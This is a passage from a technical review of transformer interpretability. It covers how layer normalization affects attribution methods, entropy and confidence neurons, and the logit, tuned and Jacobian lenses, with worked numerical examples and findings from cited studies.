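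*RelP* (2025) uses such rules in attribution patching, in place of the ordinary gradient, and reports more accurate results. The improvement may come mostly from its changes to other nonlinear steps, since Baroni and colleagues found that normalization hardly mattered in attribution patching. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, the method leaves every value in the forward run unchanged and freezes chosen terms only in the backward run. A single overlooked normalization would let the credit collapse again, so the software for vision transformers in *HiLRP* (2026) stops if any normalization runs without the rule.

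### Integrating through the normalization

Some newer methods let the scale change and still produce credits that add up. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, argues that direct logit attribution gives credit to components that only lengthen the stream, even though lengthening it cannot change the logit. In the classifiers it studies, the part of a class's weight vector that points along the stream is 32% to 44% as long as the whole vector.

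*READ* instead follows the stream in the order the network builds it, crediting each block with the change in the normalized logit when the block adds its output. It calculates this change by integrating the gradient as the output is added. *IG-Lens* (2026) extends this idea through softmax, so that the layers' credits add up to the change in a probability. The table compares these approaches for the two-component example, treating the logit of an empty stream as 0.

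| Method | Component a | Component b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Direct effect | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Integration, a enters first | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Integration, b enters first | 0 for b's step, then 0.6 for a | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley values) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Integration captures b's negative influence, and the credits still sum to the whole logit, but they depend on the order of the components. Attention heads within a layer have no natural order, unlike the layers themselves, so dividing a layer's credit among its heads requires another choice, such as averaging over all orders.

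### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at a particular answer. Its nodes include the words of the prompt, the possible next tokens, and features, which are internal patterns that often match a recognizable concept. Each edge shows how much one node contributed to another. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced features in this way through a small model of the board game Othello, treating layer normalization as linear.

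In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method for larger models at Anthropic. They train a second network to imitate the MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they add a correction for any remaining error and freeze the attention patterns and all normalization denominators at their observed values. The direct connections between features are then linear, so the edges leading into a feature add up to its input, apart from a bias.

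Ameisen and colleagues present a graph of how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention patterns cannot show. A graph with frozen denominators similarly omits a component's effect on the denominator. In the two-component example, b would have no edge to the logit, although removing b raises the logit from 0.6 to 1.

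With the corrections, the simplified model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on the chosen prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that both use the same mechanism, so they changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph. The results generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. Normalization could explain some of these, because changing a feature also changes the normalization scale in the original model but not in the graph.

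Papers from 2026 still freeze the denominators. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does so in language models, using a public software library for these graphs, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does so in transformers that generate images. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from individual neurons and uses the rules of *RelP*, which include treating the normalization scale as constant.

Researchers can keep the frozen edges and report the scale as a separate number. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) writes the log-odds between two answers, apart from a constant, as N/σ, where N is the sum of the components' contributions and σ is the scale. It compares texts containing one piece of evidence with texts containing two that agree, and splits the growth in the log-odds into a factor for N and a factor for σ. In the example of removing b, N stays at 3, so its factor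 is 1, and σ falls from 5 to 3, so its factor is 5/3.

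## Neurons that act by changing the normalization scale

Some neurons in the last layer of a language model add almost nothing to any logit but change every probability. They increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. Researchers call them entropy neurons or confidence neurons.

### How a neuron can flatten the distribution

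In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the stream hardly affect any of them. A neuron's output in these directions still affects the length of the stream. If the stream has length L and a neuron adds a vector of length n at right angles to it, the new length is √(L² + n²). Doubling the length takes a vector 1.73 times as long as the stream, and a vector a tenth as long as the stream adds only 0.5%. A smaller output can have more effect if the stream already points partly in the neuron's direction. If the stream points partly the opposite way, a small output shortens it and makes the logits larger.

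Suppose the candidates for the next token are "husky", "wolf" and "cat", with logits 2, 1 and 0, and a neuron doubles the normalization scale. This halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which sum to 5.367. The table also gives the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one token is certain and 1.10 when all three are equally likely.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
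|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Loss if "husky" is correct | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Loss if "cat" is correct | 2.41 | 1.68 |

"Husky" is still the most likely token, since rescaling preserves the order of the logits, apart from the small effect of any bias the normalization adds after dividing. The flatter distribution raises the loss by 0.27 when "husky" is correct and lowers it by 0.73 when "cat" is correct, so the neuron helps if the model would otherwise be overconfident.

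### Identifying the neurons

Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons of this kind in GPT-2 in 2023, and Gurnee and colleagues later named them entropy neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how they act. They searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with a long vector of output weights w and a low value of

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (u_t · w)/(‖u_t‖ ‖w‖),

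where u_t holds the unembedding's weights for token t. A low variance means that the neuron moves all logits by nearly the same amount. Softmax ignores such a shift, so Stolfo and colleagues centred the unembedding first, which leaves a direction that raises every logit equally with no effect at all. They selected six neurons. Because weight decay penalizes long weight vectors, they inferred that training would not have preserved these unless they were useful.

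To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalization, they replaced its activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in the loss. They did this once with the scale recomputed and once with the scale frozen. The share that depends on the scale is

1 − (average change with the scale frozen)/(average change with the scale recomputed).

Stolfo and colleagues call the first quantity the direct effect and the second the total effect. In the husky example the frozen change is zero, so the share is 1. The share turns negative when the neuron's effect through the scale partly cancels its effect on individual logits, so it is not a true fraction.

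On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large one for the six. The six also wrote almost entirely in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The scale accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where an analysis that freezes the scale would still capture most of the neurons' effect.

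Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may explain some of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M and found that the unembedding of the one trained with dropout suppressed its ten or so weakest directions more strongly. They did not test whether that version also had more entropy neurons.

### What single neurons do

One of the strongest of these neurons is neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. In ordinary web text containing a repeated six-token phrase, a similar intervention lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

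The neuron thus makes the model less confident even where copying usually works. This slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but avoids very large losses on confident mistakes. In one example, the model wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. Neuron 3228 in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B affects the loss in the same way. Not every entropy neuron flattens the distribution, since suppressing neurons 584 and 2123 in GPT-2 Small slightly raised the entropy on repeated text.

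Neuron 2378 depends on induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Its average activation on the second copy of a repeated text was about 9. Forcing one induction head to attend only to the first token lowered the activation to about 4, while replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text lowered it only to about 8. So the neuron seems to respond mostly to whether text is repeating, and much less to which token should come next.

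### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence without relying on the normalization. A token-frequency neuron adds or subtracts an amount from each logit proportional to the logarithm of that token's frequency in the training text. This moves the prediction towards or away from what a model would guess if it knew only how common each token is.

Suppose the centred log-frequencies of "husky", "wolf" and "cat" are −1, 0 and 1. A neuron that adds half of each value to the corresponding logit changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities are the same as in the table's last column, since these logits are 1, 0.5 and 0 with 0.5 added to each. But direct logit attribution assigns this neuron contributions of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, while it assigns the entropy neuron none.

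The two mechanisms have opposite effects on the common token's probability when the model already favors that token. With logits of 0, 1 and 2, doubling the scale lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.506, while the frequency neuron raises it to 0.786.

In Pythia 410M, neuron 417 of the last layer moves predictions closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) finds that the processing of rare tokens is spread across a network, not confined to a separate module.

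### Switching the mechanism off

Lengthening the residual stream cannot shrink the logits if the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their copy of GPT-2 Medium without normalization. They ranked last-layer neurons by the length of their output weights divided by LogitVar. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original, the copy and the control model with normalization. They then replaced each of these neurons' activations with its average.

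In the original, the entropy fell by over 3% and the loss changed by about 0.1%. Both effects were smaller in the control and absent in the copy. This supports the account of Stolfo and colleagues, because the neurons in the copy still had long weight vectors pointing in nearly the same directions. The weights' survival is unsurprising, since at the learning rate and weight decay Baroni and colleagues used, 500 training steps would shrink an otherwise unused weight by only about 0.3%.

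The contrast between 3% and 0.1% is less telling than it looks. If one multiplies all logits by a number a, the average loss changes at a = 1 at a rate of

average of (Σ_i p_i z_i − z_c),

where c is the correct token. This rate is zero when the model is neither over- nor underconfident on average. Near that point, a small change in scale barely affects the average loss, although it can raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others.

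The GPT-2 Medium copy is overconfident, with a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.034 instead of about 0.019. The loss of these three neurons cannot fully explain this, because the copy's entropy is almost 12% below the original's, a difference several times as large as the three neurons' effect. Weaker neurons of the same kind may also have contributed.

A test on GPT-2 Small suggests that something else is involved. Removing the top three neurons from the control lowered its entropy to that of the copy, about 2.785, but their losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly the whole original gap. The two models' predictions must therefore differ in ways that average entropy does not capture. Baroni and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the attention and MLP layers, which now receive inputs of more variable size, handle uncertainty less well.

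In GPT-2 XL the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. The copy's entropy was 2.381, below the original's 2.396 but above the control's 2.358, so further training alone made the model more confident than training and removal together. Baroni and colleagues call GPT-2 XL an exception because removing its top three neurons increased confidence. But they also found an increase in confidence, meaning a fall in entropy, in GPT-2 Medium, so they may have meant that entropy increased in GPT-2 XL.

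### Newer models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. Between 0.07% and 0.2% of last-layer neurons had both a low LogitVar and output weights in the directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and so met their criteria. In Llama-3-8B these neurons had shorter output weights than most others, so a search for long weights would have missed them.

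They gave the models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" after they replaced the entropy neurons' activations with averages. Such switches among learned knowledge, the prompt's claim and other answers occurred on only 0.1% to 1% of prompts, depending on the model. In Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, the rate was still higher than for about 99% of random sets of neurons.

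Changes in the normalization scale can't explain these switches in Llama-3-8B. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, and because RMSNorm has no bias, rescaling doesn't change which token that is. The neurons' small direct contributions must have changed the choice in some cases where the top logits were close. The experiment therefore shows that neurons with "almost no direct effect" still have some, but it shows little about confidence.

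Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, argue that several late layers jointly contribute to calibration. They deleted the weakest 5%, 10% and 15% of directions from the unembedding of Phi-2 and saw only small, mixed changes in calibration. However, this deletion leaves the entropy neurons' main mechanism intact. The neurons' output still lengthens the residual stream before normalization, and the deletion only removes a direct effect on the logits that was already almost zero. A direct test would delete those directions from the residual stream before normalization.

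Joshi and colleagues' other result is harder to explain by entropy neurons alone. They found a direction in the residual stream along which shifting the activations slightly improved Phi-2's calibration without reducing its accuracy. This direction lies at least partly outside those the unembedding ignores. The result did not carry over to Mistral or LLaMA-2.

Entropy neurons might also explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concluded that they cannot, because it found mostly the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights. But the comparison covers only weights, and the same neuron could be more active in one model than in the other.

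*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions from supplied documents. Software often treats high entropy in these models as a warning that an answer is made up. Disabling five induction heads made the entropy neurons less active, and disabling 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy. A correct answer copied from a document can therefore look more uncertain than it would without the entropy neurons. The induction heads still lowered entropy overall, so the neurons offset only part of the confidence gained from copying.

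Their remedy multiplies the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. With Llama-2-7B on one set of questions, the chance of ranking a made-up answer above a sound one was 0.65 using the maximum entropy alone and 0.72 using the remedy. The measure of the heads alone scored between 0.67 and 0.73 in four settings, so the gain may not come from correcting for entropy neurons.

### Consequences for explanation

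Methods that freeze the scale, such as direct logit attribution and attribution graphs, give an ideal entropy neuron no credit for any token. This is right when explaining why "husky" beat "wolf", since the neuron favors neither, but it leaves out the entire cause when explaining why the model gave "husky" a probability of 0.506 and not 0.665.

Switching to logit differences does not help if one still adds up direct contributions. The neuron makes no direct contribution to the husky and wolf logits, and so none to their difference. But its presence halves that difference from 1 to 0.5 and lowers the log-odds of "husky" from 0.69 to 0.03. Removing the neuron and recomputing the normalization reveals both changes.

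Such an experiment can also credit a neuron with restoring the correct behavior when it only changes the scale. Suppose the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one is 2 on a clean prompt and −2 on a corrupted one. Copying an entropy neuron's activation from the clean run doubles the scale in the corrupted run, which moves the difference to −1. By the usual activation patching metric, the neuron has restored a quarter of the correct behavior, although it carries no information about which answer is right. Repeating the patch with the scale frozen would give a score of zero.

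## Reading a prediction from intermediate layers

Researchers use the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, to see how a prediction develops and at which layer it first appears. They treat an intermediate layer's residual stream as though it were the final layer's and read a provisional prediction from it.

If h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and W the unembedding, the lens gives the probabilities

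lens_ℓ = softmax(Norm(h_ℓ) · W).

The final stream is h_ℓ plus the outputs of all later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the logit lens as setting those later outputs to zero. During training, the final normalization and the unembedding receive only final streams, so the lens works only to the extent that earlier streams have the same format.

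### A scale that changes with depth

The lens divides each layer's stream by that stream's own normalization scale. Write N for a token's logit before this division and σ for the scale, so that the lens logit is z = N/σ. If the next layer adds d to N and changes the scale to σ′, the lens logit changes by

d/σ′ − z(1 − σ/σ′).

Suppose N is 10 and σ is 5, which gives a lens logit of 2. The next layer adds 1 to N and raises σ to 5.5. The lens logit is now 11/5.5, which is still 2, so the layer appears to have no effect on the token's logit. Direct logit attribution would assign the layer a positive contribution, because that method divides every addition to N by the final value of σ.

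The stream usually grows with depth, so additions of equal size are smaller relative to it in later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. Relative to the stream, the layers' outputs became much smaller around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. Yet the lens predictions began to approach the final output at about the depth where this drop occurred. Evidently, a small addition can change the lens prediction more than a large one if it points in a direction that strongly affects the unembedding's output.

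Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction of the next token. Their evidence includes a test that doesn't depend on the lens, in which skipping one of these later layers at earlier positions in the text had little effect on the computation at later positions.

Dividing every layer's stream by the final scale would make equal additions change the logits by equal amounts. Apart from the effect of any biases, it would also leave each layer's ranking of the tokens unchanged. But the logits of early layers would be so small that softmax would give all tokens nearly equal probabilities.

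### Weights fitted to the last layer

After the division, the final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which training has adjusted to the final stream. The relative sizes of the coordinates can be quite different in earlier streams. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two coordinates that begin to vary enormously at layer 4 and dominate the stream's variation. With these two excluded, the pattern of variation still drifted steadily from layer to layer, and in many models it changed sharply at the last one.

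An experiment on GPT-2 Medium suggests how much such weights matter. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) collected residual streams from 100 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. They applied the logit lens just before and just after the layer normalization at the start of each layer. At layer 15, the normalization removed "the", "not" and "a" from the ten highest-ranked tokens and brought in "subsidiaries", "combining", "downtown" and "Redmond". At each of the four layers for which they list examples, "the" lost more probability than any other token.

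Katz and Belinkov interpret layer normalization as a filter that removes function words before the layer processes its input. Dividing by the scale cannot do this alone, because the lens then applies the final normalization, which cancels any change of scale, so the learned weights and biases must be involved. If one layer's weights can reorder the tokens this much, rankings made by applying the last layer's weights to other layers are somewhat suspect. Omitting the final normalization does not help, because the top tokens then seemed unrelated to the text. Katz and Belinkov did not intervene on the model, so they cannot say how much the filtering affects its predictions.

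### A chess network that normalizes after each addition

The logit lens needs a further change for networks that normalize the stream after every addition. The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a 15-layer transformer of this kind, which outputs a probability for each legal move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward blocks to zero but kept the later normalizations, without their biases. Each of these normalizations then only centres and rescales the vector and multiplies its coordinates by learned weights. The repeated rescaling is harmless, but a reading after the fifth layer is also multiplied by the weights of ten more layers in turn, and training adjusted those weights to different inputs from the ones they now receive.

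The readings were still good enough to play chess. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating rose from 351 for the bare input to about 1,000 in the middle layers and 2,268 for the full network. In many chess puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not.

This alone is weak evidence that the network had solved the puzzle and then discarded the solution, because a puzzle counts if any earlier reading gets it right. The evidence is stronger for the 63.4% of these puzzles that were still solved after the last attention block, where the lens leaves out only one block. Sandmann and colleagues also steered the network away from its late preference for safe play, which recovered 71.7% of the solutions. However, 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and steering towards aggressive play might favor sacrifices whether or not the network had worked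 them out.

### Equal steps that look like a jump

Even if the normalization and unembedding suited every layer perfectly, softmax could make a steady change in a logit look sudden. Suppose a model has GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and every token starts with a logit of 0. Each of four layers then raises the logit of "Paris" by 4 and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| After layer | Logit | Log-odds | Probability | Rise in probability |
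|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −10.8 | 0.00002 | |
| 1 | 4 | −6.8 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 8 | −2.8 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.2 | 0.994 | 0.230 |

Each of the four layers adds the same amount to the logit for "Paris", so a plot of the logit or log-odds is a straight line. The probability, however, stays nearly flat for two layers and then jumps at the third. If the prompt had given "Paris" a head start of 4, the jump would have come at the second layer instead.

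The jump shows where "Paris" overtakes all other tokens combined, which is useful for deciding how early the network could stop. It doesn't show which layer contributed most. Log-odds are better for comparing layers. Unlike raw logits, they aren't affected by a constant added to every logit, which may differ from layer to layer. But layer normalization still distorts them.

### Bias and the tuned lens

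Because of these mismatches, the logit lens can favor some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over many texts, both in the final output and in the lens. They compared the two sets of averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ_v p(v) · log₂(p(v)/q_ℓ(v)),

where p(v) is the average probability of token v in the final output and q_ℓ(v) is its average in the lens at layer ℓ. A lens can make poor predictions for individual texts and still score zero, provided that it gives each token the right probability on average.

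In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically understates a token's average probability by a factor of 16. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. GPT-Neo is an unfavorable case, since the logit lens works reasonably well in GPT-2. But the lens also does poorly in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where its top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

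A bias this large makes it hard to interpret the predictions at successive layers as a belief that the network updates as it processes the text. Much of the change between layers would come from the lens's bias shrinking, which one could predict without seeing the text.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a replacement. It learns a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ, and applies the logit lens to the result:

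tuned lens_ℓ(h) = logit lens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ).

The vector adds the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final stream. Training starts from the identity map and adjusts it for 250 steps to bring the lens's output closer to the model's final output, while the model stays fixed. Because the target is the model's own output and not the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks.

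The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better at every layer. To check whether it relied on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the stream whose removal most changed the lens's output. They then removed the same directions from the stream inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

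The lenses they released may understate what the method can do. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), the 2025 version of their paper describes those lenses as severely undertrained and reports that lenses trained with a different optimizer get much closer to the model's output.

### Skipping ahead to the answer

A researcher reading an early layer may want to see the model's intermediate steps rather than a close match to its final output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. One prompt asks for the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, so the model has to get from "Mars" to "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens showed only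 meaningless word fragments before 58%, then "Mars", and then "red".

In the first third of the network, the matrix of the tuned lens had almost no effect. Removing the vector b made the tuned lens's output nearly identical to that of the logit lens. The tuned lens's better predictions in these layers therefore came from b, which is the same for every text. If Gurnee and colleagues also started training from a translation that changes nothing, too little training could have produced the same pattern.

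They propose the Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned translation with a measured one. For each layer they compute how a small change in the stream h at position t affects the final stream at the same position and all later ones, and they average the result over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t.

The lens is then softmax(Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) · W), which reduces to the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Because the average includes later positions, the lens shows words the model is inclined to produce at some point, not just as the next token.

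On six kinds of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found the right word most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other two lenses. But the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token, and in most layers even the logit lens came closer to the final output. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful in practice, particularly in later layers.

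The tuned lens doesn't always repeat the model's answer, though. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applied it to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models as they read sequences from an artificial random process with known probabilities. The lens's predictions from the early and middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the models' final outputs were. The lens was never given the true probabilities, so this information must have come from the models.

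Several researchers have since tried to improve the Jacobian lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that a single average hides which pairs of positions carry the effect, and that positions with stronger effects influence the reading more. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster and combines the eight averages into one matrix.

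The R-lens, from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026), computes the derivatives while holding the normalization scale constant, as Ali and colleagues do when they trace credit back through a transformer. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. The R-lens's advantage was absent in the smallest models and grew with model size. The R-lens also changes the derivatives of the MLP layers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from holding the normalization scale constant.

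It is also unclear how well the Jacobian lens works on models outside the original study. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it in that much older model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) had mixed results with language models that receive images through an added component. It measured how often each lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the parts of a picture that show a dog, minus how often it did so on parts that show a cat. In one large model, the Jacobian lens distinguished the animals starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it ranked "dog" above "cat" even on cats. In three Qwen models, however, the Jacobian lens did poorly, and the logit lens was better in the late layers.

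Subtracting one word's logit from the other's is a useful precaution with any lens, because it removes whatever the lens adds equally to all logits. It doesn't remove a constant bias toward one of the two words, but testing on a second set of pictures in which the other word is correct reveals such a bias.

### Dating a prediction

Researchers often summarize a lens's readings by the layer at which a prediction appears or settles. Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top-ranked token no longer changes. They expected examples with greater depth to be harder, so they compared depth with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing. On 8 of 11 tasks, the correlation was higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. On a task about recognizing duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with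 the logit lens, so examples that took longer to learn tended to settle later in the network according to the tuned lens but earlier according to the logit lens.

The layer where a prediction seems to start forming also depends on the lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to its opposite, "worst". With the logit lens, the relevant components appeared only at layers 9 to 11, and earlier layers looked like noise. With a tuned lens, they appeared six layers earlier. *The Depth of a Prediction* found that the depth at which a model settles on a word helps predict how long people take to read it, but this effect nearly disappears with the logit lens.

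The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though it trained the lenses only once and only for some layers. Reporting more than one measure is a reasonable precaution. *The Convergence Gap* (2026), which finds that instruction-tuned models settle on their predictions later than their base models, treats its tuned-lens curves as estimates. It checks them against the logit lens and against measures that don't use the final output as a reference.

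### Dividing a probability among the layers

The method in *IG-Lens* is meant to answer the question of onset more exactly by dividing the final probability of a token among the layers. Let f(h) be the probability that the logit lens assigns to the token when the stream is h, with the normalization and softmax included. The method starts from a baseline, the average stream over all positions in the text, and moves in straight lines from one layer's stream to the next. Each layer's share is the integrated gradient along the line that leads to it:

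share_ℓ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(h_{ℓ−1} + α(h_ℓ − h_{ℓ−1})) · (h_ℓ − h_{ℓ−1}) dα.

Integrated gradients always add up to the change in the score along the path, so the integral is the value of f at the end of the line minus its value at the start:

share_ℓ = f(h_ℓ) − f(h_{ℓ−1}).

Each share is therefore the difference between two successive logit-lens probabilities. Adding the shares cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final probability minus the baseline probability. The paper acknowledges that this step is elementary. Its default calculation uses no gradients.

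The sum of the shares is exact without freezing the normalization scale, but the individual shares can still be wrong. Suppose the lens probability at layer ℓ differs by e_ℓ from the probability given by a lens suited to that layer. The layer's share is then wrong by e_ℓ − e_{ℓ−1}, and the next layer's share by e_{ℓ+1} − e_ℓ. The error e_ℓ cancels in the sum but distorts both shares.

The shares also reproduce the jump that softmax creates. In the "Paris" example, the four layers get 0.001, 0.055, 0.708 and 0.230. The same subtraction works for any quantity computed from the lens, including the log-odds, for which each layer would get 4.

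In the paper's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi. "Capital" gets 0.959 of its probability at layer 12, while "anoi", the second part of the city's name, gets 0.59 at layer 16, the last one. But the example divides the probability only among layers 12 to 16, so layer 12's share includes everything from earlier layers, and "capital" could have become predictable much earlier.

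The software sets the onset at the layer where the running sum of the shares' absolute values reaches a fixed fraction of the total. A layer that lowers the probability therefore counts towards the onset just like one that raises it. For "capital", layer 14's share of −0.081 counts as 0.081. The paper proposes using signed shares in future and requiring the running total to stay above the threshold through the last layer.

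The shares leave out whatever a layer contributes by influencing later layers. If an early layer retrieves the fact that the capital is Hanoi in a form the unembedding can't use, and a later layer converts it, the later layer gets all the credit. *IG-Lens* accepts this limitation to keep the sum exact.

The paper therefore proposes testing whether removing the layer where a prediction supposedly begins lowers the token's probability more than removing other layers does. It also proposes checking whether predictions of harder tokens begin at later layers, but it reports no results for either test. A negative result on the first test would be evidence against the method, but perhaps weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because later layers can compensate for a removed component (self-repair) and hide its importance.
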